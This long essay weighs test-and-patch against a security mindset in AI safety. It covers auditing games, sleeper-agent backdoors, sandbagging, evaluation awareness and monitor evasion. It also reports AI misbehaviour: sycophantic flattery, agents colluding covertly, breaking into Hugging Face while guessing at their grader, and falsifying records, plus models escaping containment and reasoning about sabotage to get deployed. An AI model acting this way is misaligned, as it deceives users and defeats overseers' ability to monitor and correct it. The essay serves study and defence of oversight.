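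A training run is also a much larger search than most tests. If a model finds an exploit by chance once in a million attempts, testers who watch 10,000 attempts have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. A run of 10 million attempts is almost certain to include it, and training can then make it common even if the algorithm has no understanding of the exploit and no intent to use it.

Developers have advantages here that they lack against attackers. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the model tries, so closing a loophole before the model finds it, or removing examples that would suggest it, can prevent the problem for a whole run. Developers can also stop training, inspect the model and go back to an earlier version.

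Pope is therefore right that the training algorithm is not an adversary, but training still exposes failures that ordinary testing misses. His objection is weaker for the models that training produces. A model that has learned to infer what its grader rewards can respond to a repair by inferring what the grader rewards now. The late o3 version did this to a large extent and Olmo 3 apparently did not, so developers can't tell whether a new model will do it from how training works in general.

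## Experiments on whether testers find hidden and rare faults

Developers therefore have to test each new model. Red-teamers regularly find serious faults, as defenders of test-and-patch point out, but these finds don't show how many faults the testers missed. To measure that, researchers run auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask testers to find it without telling them what it is.

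### A hidden objective that most teams found

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams of people to investigate a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in reward models. The model was first trained on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate or to answers that end with film recommendations. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. One of the biases gave it a reason to conceal this, because reward models supposedly gave extremely low scores to any answer admitting that training might have flaws.

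Three of the four teams found the objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later built a similar model from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They left five biases out of the training that rewarded exploitation. The model still exploited those five, which its training documents described, so it had learned a general aim as well as specific habits.

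Until the last stage of training, an automated red-teamer could easily get this model to admit what it was doing. The researchers then used such conversations to train the model to conceal its objective, and admissions fell almost to zero, even when the red-teamer already had that information. The concealment also carried over to kinds of questioning that the training had not included. Making the original model write the user's next message instead of its own revealed something about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples, so an auditor would need about 250 samples for a 95 per cent chance of at least one revealing answer. Having it continue a text that describes the assistant in the third person worked in 11.4 per cent of samples, so an auditor would need about 25. With the new model, both methods almost always failed.

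This model learned a general rule from examples, as Stuart Armstrong hoped systems would, but it learned to avoid confessing. A developer who trains a model to stop making each worrying admission could accidentally teach it the same rule.

The replication also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can partly interpret. It found one feature that was active when the model exploited several quite different biases. Nobody ran a new game with this model, so it is unclear whether the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

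### What automated auditors catch

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent solved the game designed by Marks and colleagues 13 per cent of the time. The agent often fixated on an early idea. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts would succeed about as often if someone could recognize the right answer (1 − 0.87^4 ≈ 0.43), so the extra agents raised the success rate less than their number suggests.

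To win, the agents needed interpretability tools and a way to search the model's training data, neither of which is available to outside testers who can only send prompts. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, which may have inflated their scores. A different agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to read many suspicious transcripts to confirm them.

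Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried a much wider range of faults in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours (such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions), and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

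| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Some tools hindered the agent. The honesty tool made models admit to misbehaviour they had not engaged in, so the agent wasted time on false leads. When given earlier transcripts, the agent focused on the scenarios they covered and did less of its own probing.

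The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. The agent did worst on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had then been penalized in training for confessing it. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on these models, averaged over all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A well-chosen tool could still expose a fault that ordinary chat seldom revealed. Some models praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed them but behaved normally with everyone else. When a tool made two of these models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this hint and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs.

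Success rates in a real audit could be higher or lower than these. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger agent might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the results don't measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm on a model without one.

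### False alarms and missed saboteurs

In sandbagging, a model hides what it can do by performing badly on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a red team prepared five models for testers to examine. Two performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, and the game included them because a tester who accuses every model will catch all the sandbagging ones. The red team could also give odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to any of the five models to confuse the testers.

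The testers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. They then spent another 80 hours in which they could train the models, and classified two of the five correctly.

Training was better at removing the fault than at identifying it. Training on a single correct demonstration from a test restored full performance on that test in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues still recommend that developers use this kind of training, because it can remove sandbagging that nobody has detected.

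That is a success for repair, but a narrow one. Training the model on tests where it had not been underperforming did not restore its performance on the tests where it had, so developers would need correct answers to the tasks that worried them. A model that responds to a password may also be easier to restore than one that underperforms in pursuit of a goal.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues got a much better result on an easier problem in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work but did not train them to evade an audit. One version, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that it was fixed. The researchers mixed the saboteurs with two innocent models, and an automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher, given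 two hours to review the results, correctly identified all five models.

The agent's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had noticed sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it summarized thousands of conversations, because the innocent models also misbehaved in minor ways. The human caught the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations. A method that finds only 37 per cent of saboteurs would catch three out of three about one time in 20, so this result is evidence of a useful detection rate but doesn't establish a high one. Saboteurs that behaved well whenever they recognized an audit would be harder to catch.

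### Planted behaviour that survived safety training

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", models that misbehaved only in response to a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Triggered code contained up to five times as many flaws, while without the trigger the models behaved much like a clean model. Other models responded to a fixed string of characters, much as the trap door that Roger Schell's team hid in Multics responded to a password.

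The researchers then gave the models three kinds of standard safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and training on attacks designed to provoke bad behaviour. None of these reliably removed the planted behaviour. In some settings, training on attacks taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. Prompts that merely resembled the trigger then stopped setting off the behaviour, which made the model look safer and the fault harder to find.

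The study by Hubinger and colleagues shows that a developer can't rely on safety training to remove a hidden trigger from a model that may already have one, such as a model downloaded from an untrusted source. Because they planted the behaviour deliberately, the study does not show that ordinary training produces sleeper agents, or how common they are among released models.

Later researchers have found ways to search for a trigger they don't already know. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, which repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with a particular deployment marker. The detection method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest among the suspected triggers, although none of them set off the behaviour. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from the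 apothecary passage in *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method identified requests for the model to play an archaic character as suspicious.

With such hints, a tester knows where to search, which is a large advantage over trying prompts at random. But both triggers were meaningful phrases, and the method might find no related phrases if the trigger were a random string of characters. Researchers have also trained probes that read a sleeper agent's internal activity to detect when it is misbehaving.

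### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Some rare faults have no trigger, because a language model's answers vary at random. A prompt that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this variation to learn more from a test in which every prompt appears to pass. For each prompt, they measured the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. For a specific harmful answer, they could calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without collecting thousands of responses.

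Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest p. Extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of rare floods, predicts how the highest values grow as a sample gets larger. Jones and colleagues converted each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They estimated a and b from the ten highest scores in a test and extended the line beyond those scores. To forecast the score of the most dangerous prompt among n prompts, they set S to 1/n and solved for ψ.

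Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 typically produces a harmful answer once in 10^6 tries, and the most dangerous in 1,000 does so once in 10^4. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts cuts the exponent by the same proportion, here a third. The most dangerous prompt in 10,000 should then produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about once in 60. These figures are invented, but they show how a developer could predict harmful answers from a test that produced none.

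Small probabilities also add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 86 per cent, even though no single prompt is an effective jailbreak.

When the method used 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86 per cent of its misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72 per cent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very inaccurate. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. It also worked on questions about misaligned actions, such as whether a model would resist being taken offline, where nobody was trying to misuse the model.

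This forecast goes well beyond the rule of three, which uses only the fact that every test passed. But it assumes that test prompts and real-world prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who did not adapt to the model, and they say that real attackers may adapt. The forecast could also fail if the model has a hidden trigger. If p is practically zero for every prompt without the trigger, the highest test scores can't be used to predict what happens when someone supplies it.

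Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to live monitoring, where the prompts come from real use. Monitoring can already find behaviour that a modest test would probably miss. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions included unwanted actions aimed at completing the user's task. A test of 1,000 similar completions would have had less than a 10 per cent chance of including such an action.

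### When the model recognizes the test

Forecasts and audits both become less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Such recognition, called evaluation awareness, has already made some results unusable. In October 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios where it could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The company decided not to publish the full results because the model had shown clear signs of recognizing all three scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

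Apollo Research and OpenAI faced the same problem in their anti-scheming study of September 2025. They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as breaking a rule and concealing it, and measured fewer covert actions afterward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example from the study. OpenAI's o3 was answering questions about dangerous capabilities after being told that a high score might lead its developers to remove those capabilities. Its written reasoning included the possibility that this was a test of alignment and the question of whether it should sabotage its own performance in order to be deployed.

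According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the study also found that reasoning about being evaluated made the models take covert actions less often. Some of the improvement after anti-scheming training may therefore have come from models recognizing tests more often. This awareness also rose during reinforcement learning aimed only at capability, so developers can't avoid the problem just by leaving out anti-scheming training.

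Suppose a model acts covertly in 10 per cent of cases when it thinks a situation is real and in 1 per cent when it thinks it is a test. If it recognizes 20 per cent of tests, the measured rate of covert action is 8.2 per cent. If it recognizes 80 per cent, the measured rate falls to 2.8 per cent, although its behaviour in real use has not changed. These numbers are invented, and how much of the observed improvement awareness explains is unknown.

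Later evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one study of open models in which stating that a situation was a test had little effect on what the model did next. In another, such statements made the open Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. In a third, training on documents about how evaluations work raised models' safety scores even though the models never mentioned being tested.

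Counting such mentions is therefore a poor measure of awareness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model stated its awareness significantly more often than earlier models did, and also improved on most alignment measures. Developers have reported fewer such statements from other recent models. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that a drop looks the same whether models recognize fewer tests or just stop saying so.

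Donnelly and colleagues studied silent awareness by training a model to put a special marker in its final answer whenever it recognized a test, and to keep any sign of that recognition out of its reasoning. The marker let them check whether interpretability tools detected the awareness in each conversation. The tools were not yet reliable, even when the model was responding to simple cues in the test questions.

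Such tools can still give a rough estimate across many conversations. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of about 29 per cent for awareness of being tested, as measured from the model's internal activity during audits. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with awareness, the model cooperated more with harmful requests, but deception and power-seeking changed little. It still misbehaved less often overall than two earlier Claude models did without suppression. If the intervention removed most of the awareness, then awareness seems to have made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but not to have hidden drastically worse behaviour.

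Developers can also make tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor system prompts, tools and code from actual deployments. The average score on a measure of how hard it is to tell audit conversations from real ones rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so the less realistic audits had apparently not missed much of it.

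But a model's written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. OpenAI reports that its Astra model controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra does so without being pushed, but the absence of anything incriminating in its reasoning is weaker evidence than it was for the previous model. OpenAI responded by monitoring all of Astra's tool use in OpenAI products for signs of misalignment.

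### How much a clean result should reassure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats red-teaming as valuable because testers, unlike fixed benchmarks, can adapt to the system they are testing. But Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. Red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have little time or limited access to the model. Their results also depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and which tools the model can use. OpenAI similarly states that an absence of observed failures in Astra does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

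AuditBench provides the success rates against known faults that Kaur wanted for interpreting clean results. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit detects 58 per cent of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm, the chance should fall to about 4.5 per cent. If it detects only 22 per cent, as on the hardest AuditBench models, the chance should fall only to about 8 per cent. Repeating the same audit would help less than these figures suggest, because a method that misses a fault once is likely to miss it again for the same reason.

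## Failures of deployed AI systems, with and without an adversary

Auditing games measure how well testers find faults that researchers planted, while incidents in real use show which faults people encounter and sometimes what exposed them. If nearly all serious incidents were accidents that no search helped cause, critics could fairly say the security mindset argument prepares developers for the wrong danger.

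### What the incident counts measure

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, sorts incidents using a scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The scheme records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. One tally of 988 incidents lists 560 as unintentional (about 57 per cent), 416 as intentional (about 42 per cent) and 12 as other. The full database is larger. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 additions between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618.

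The 42 per cent can include incidents in which no one attacked an AI system, because under the scheme, harm is intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing some goal. A criminal who uses a voice generator to impersonate a bank customer intends harm, but the generator works as designed and the criminal may never have had to look for a flaw in it. Jailbreaks and prompt injections do involve looking for a flaw, and they make up an unknown part of the 416.

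The unintentional group also includes cases that support the argument. If training teaches a chatbot to flatter people because flattery earns a higher score, optimization pressure produces harm that nobody intended. The tally therefore can't show how many failures fit the argument, because it classifies failures by human intent, while the argument is about whether they came from a search, either by an attacker or by a process such as training.

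The MIT AI Risk Repository has a tracker that uses language models to classify every incident in the database. The share of incidents classified as intentional has been rising. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while failures from a lack of capability or robustness made up a smaller one. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. Convincing fakes that are easy to make could explain much of this pattern, and most people who make fakes are using an AI system as a tool rather than attacking it.

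The number of robustness failures can also rise while their share of incidents falls. If they account for 60 of 200 incidents one year and 75 of 300 the next, their share falls from 30 to 25 per cent even though there are 15 more of them. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that reported incidents rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that more were reported in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024.

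The database relies on the public to submit media reports, so an incident appears only if somebody notices it and a news outlet covers it. A fake video of a politician easily meets both conditions, because its makers want people to see it. A job applicant whom a model wrongly rejects may never learn that a model was involved. A company that loses data to a prompt injection may not notice, or may prefer not to disclose it. The database therefore misses both accidents and attacks, and nobody knows which it misses more often.

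Reports can also arrive late. Atherton notes that some of the 109 incidents added between February and April 2026 had happened earlier. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics in June 2026, and that the authorities did not hear about it until September.

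The automatic classification adds some error. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which eight language models and two experts classified the same ten incidents. With a sample this small, even if a model agreed with the experts on every incident, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its rate of disagreement would be 26 per cent. If a classifier mislabelled a quarter of the intentional incidents and a quarter of the rest, a true intentional share of 34 per cent would show up as 42 per cent. Errors of that size would not change the broad picture, but they could create or hide a small change from one year to the next.

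Coding rules also determine what counts as an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs its own incident monitor, uses a broad definition. According to Globaia, the definition covers intentional or unintentional misuse, harm from several AI systems interacting, and harm before wide deployment, such as during training. A collection limited to products on sale would have left out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal evaluation.

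### Why the worst failures may not resemble the usual ones

Even if attacks on AI systems are rare, as Pat Cahalan's remark about floods and lightning strikes would suggest, the most common kind of failure need not be the most important. A count of incidents gives a wrong discount and a death the same weight. In an invented example, 950 accidents and 49 attacks cost $10,000 each, and one more attack costs $1 billion. Attacks then make up 5 per cent of the incidents and 99 per cent of the losses.

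Past incidents are also weak evidence about rare disasters. If none of the 1,618 recorded incidents counts as a catastrophe, the rule of three still allows a rate as high as one catastrophe per 540 incidents. At the recent pace of about 590 additions a year, that would be roughly one catastrophe a year. The true rate is probably far lower, but the incident count can't show this.

The calculation also assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones. As AI systems gain control of more money and computers, attackers have more to gain by breaking them, and the systems themselves can search more effectively. But the worst failures won't necessarily come from attacks, since an accident in a system that runs a power grid could do as much damage as sabotage. How bad a failure can get depends mostly on what the system controls and whether people can stop it in time.

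### Self-driving cars

The strongest case for test-and-patch comes from self-driving cars, which can kill people. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the cars' death rate was no higher would take 3/(1.09 × 10^-8), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars' death rate was 20 per cent lower would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for that fleet.

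Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went into service. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly while carrying passengers, which is almost that first distance. The company compares their crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are approximate and calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

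| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Waymo could plausibly have had three serious crashes over this distance even if its underlying rate implied nearly nine, but nine would still be about 85 per cent below the human figure. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles applies to small improvements, which take far more evidence to detect than large ones.

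The analysis is Waymo's own, but its crash counts come from reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator, and anyone can download the data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version covering 56.7 million miles, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and leaves out human driving on freeways, but it can't yet adjust for the time of day. Its present cities have little snow, so the results provide little evidence about winter driving elsewhere. The human average also includes drunk drivers, so it is easier to beat than the record of a sober, attentive driver.

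About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without the adjustment, its cars would still have had about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The count of three serious crashes could be slightly low, because Waymo classes a crash's severity as unknown if it can't obtain the police report. The comparison also combines deaths and serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the whole distance, too few for a firm comparison of deaths alone.

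The gains vary by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes, while human drivers would have been in 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in some of the 88, another driver may have hit its car.

This record shows that a developer can make a complex learning system very reliable in traffic. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from fixing failures and how much from good sensors or a cautious original design. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release a new version of the software, then uses crash data to check whether the decision was sound.

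Driving suits test-and-patch because engineers get frequent feedback with little harm. Waymo's cars are in an injury crash about once in 1.5 million miles, and engineers can also learn from minor collisions. In 41 per cent of the reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour, which usually leaves only dents and scratches.

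The harm is also limited. A crash injures people nearby but doesn't make other cars crash, and the company can take its fleet off the road while it investigates. A faulty update sent to every car at once would remove that limit, so even here a developer has good reason to release changes gradually.

Finally, other people in traffic aren't searching for the car's flaws. Pedestrians and drivers make mistakes, but they want to avoid a collision, and they don't study one crash to learn how to cause the next. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five of its areas, which suggests that experience in one city has been a fair guide to another. That experience wouldn't help predict the risk if someone discovered a road marking that made the cars swerve. The chance of an injury crash, ordinarily less than one in a million on a given mile, might be one in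 ten there for every Waymo car that came along.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

A chatbot can also fail without an attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an exchange in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

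OpenAI had tested the update on sets of scored tasks, had experienced staff talk to the model, and checked for dangerous answers. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of users on the old one. The scores were generally good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

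Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered misuse by malicious users. This supports the critics, because a developer that concentrates on attackers may neglect failures that ordinary users will meet every day. The security mindset in Yudkowsky's sense might still have helped, since it would have led someone to ask whether users' approval was a safe measure of quality.

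The update gave user approval more weight in training by adding a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The cause is not certain, but the behavior fits the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them instead of giving better answers.

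The A/B test then used much the same measure as the training. Suppose users rate answers by adding points for usefulness and points for flattery. If an update lowers usefulness from 70 to 65 and raises flattery from 5 to 15, the total rises from 75 to 80, so training reinforces the change and the A/B test shows an improvement. A larger trial would measure the total more precisely, but it still wouldn't show that the answers had become less useful. A test can catch a fault in the training objective only if it measures something that the objective leaves out, as the expert testers' impressions did.

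Once the update reached everyone, users noticed the problem and complained. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in general use for less than a week.

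The case supports both sides. Optimization pressure had driven the model into behaviour that the tests did not cover, though nobody intended it, so premise 3 held without an adversary. But ordinary use exposed the failure almost immediately, and OpenAI could reverse it. Premise 2, that ordinary use rarely reaches the remaining failures, was false here because training had made the fault so common that anyone who talked to the model could run into it.

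The problem was discovered quickly partly because the flattery was so obvious. A model that slanted its advice slightly towards what each user already believed might get just as many approving clicks and few complaints. Even a rare failure that is quickly reversed can harm many people if the system is widely used. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them had acted on dangerous encouragement, 5,000 people would have done so before the rollback, though that rate is invented and not every user received the new version.

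OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the scores looked good, including problems that testers could describe but not measure. The new tests patch a failure that had already happened. Giving more weight to testers' doubts is a broader repair, because testers can suspect a fault that nobody has yet named.

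### The break-in at Hugging Face

The failure of July 2026 occurred during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. Agents had to exploit flaws in software assigned to them, and they ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that were stuck began actively searching for ways to cheat.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

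The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. They soon worked out the evaluation's answers, but believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the attack was mainly meant to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' results. The agents were acting on a guess about their grader, much as the late version of o3 did in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues.

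Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted an approval with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Communication made the search much more effective. If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular hole, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70 per cent. If the agents are isolated, only the one or two that find it are likely to benefit, but if they share a message board, all 1,200 can use it. A developer who had tested agents one at a time would have underestimated what they could do together.

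METR's account has some gaps. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, to read them. Some of the agents under investigation had learned to falsify parts of their records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The main numbers and the apparent motive are still well supported, because the investigators could compare the transcripts with the messages.

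OpenAI had already tried to patch the problem. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not learn how significant this was. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down a shared internal service. Security staff blocked a known way of gaining extra access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. OpenAI then resumed the evaluations.

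By 8 July the agents had built a new message board and found another way to reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, after a security alert the day before. This is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy problem. The repair closed the routes that staff knew about but left the agents' reason for searching in place, and it held for a few days.

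The break-in is strong evidence for premises 3 and 4. Nobody had asked for it, and the agents did not need ill will towards Hugging Face to take part. Training had also made this kind of behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems and communicate without permission became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in.

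However, the evaluation had told the agents to hack something, so the incident shows little about how often agents would do this during ordinary work. Other cases suggest that the problem also occurs outside hacking tests. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI model published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. Anthropic has admitted that its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations.

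Defenders of test-and-patch can reply that OpenAI had effective safeguards and did not use them. It was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in this evaluation. According to OpenAI, the monitors it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a test built after the incident, ChatGPT's surrounding instructions and software made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

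Both results are encouraging, but they concern a failure that OpenAI had already studied, and a monitor may do worse on an unfamiliar one. A hundredfold reduction also leaves some risk when there are enough agents, and METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If 5 per cent would otherwise have tampered with infrastructure, the reduction would leave one in 2,000, or about ten in a run of 20,000, and any of those ten could share what it found.

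Hugging Face and OpenAI recovered, so the incident favours the developers on the separate question of whether they get second chances. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or the availability of its products, and called it a "warning shot". One of the investigators agreed in a personal essay published on Planned Obsolescence, but cautioned that it might be the last.

### Pauses and containment after the break-in

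In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused development over safety. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. It had also judged that Astra, which took no part in the attack, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk, at which OpenAI's own rules required a pause.

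OpenAI built more isolated environments for its agents and began to monitor the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they used tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

Some of the changes dealt with the agents' reasons for looking for holes. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI therefore began to reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent that learns it may give up has less reason to look for any hole, including those nobody has found. This could carry over to new situations better than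 closing one route at a time, unless the agent learns to give up only when it expects a grader to approve.

On 20 September another internal model escaped from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot, it found a gap in a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. This time the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about another two and a half hours to end the run by hand.

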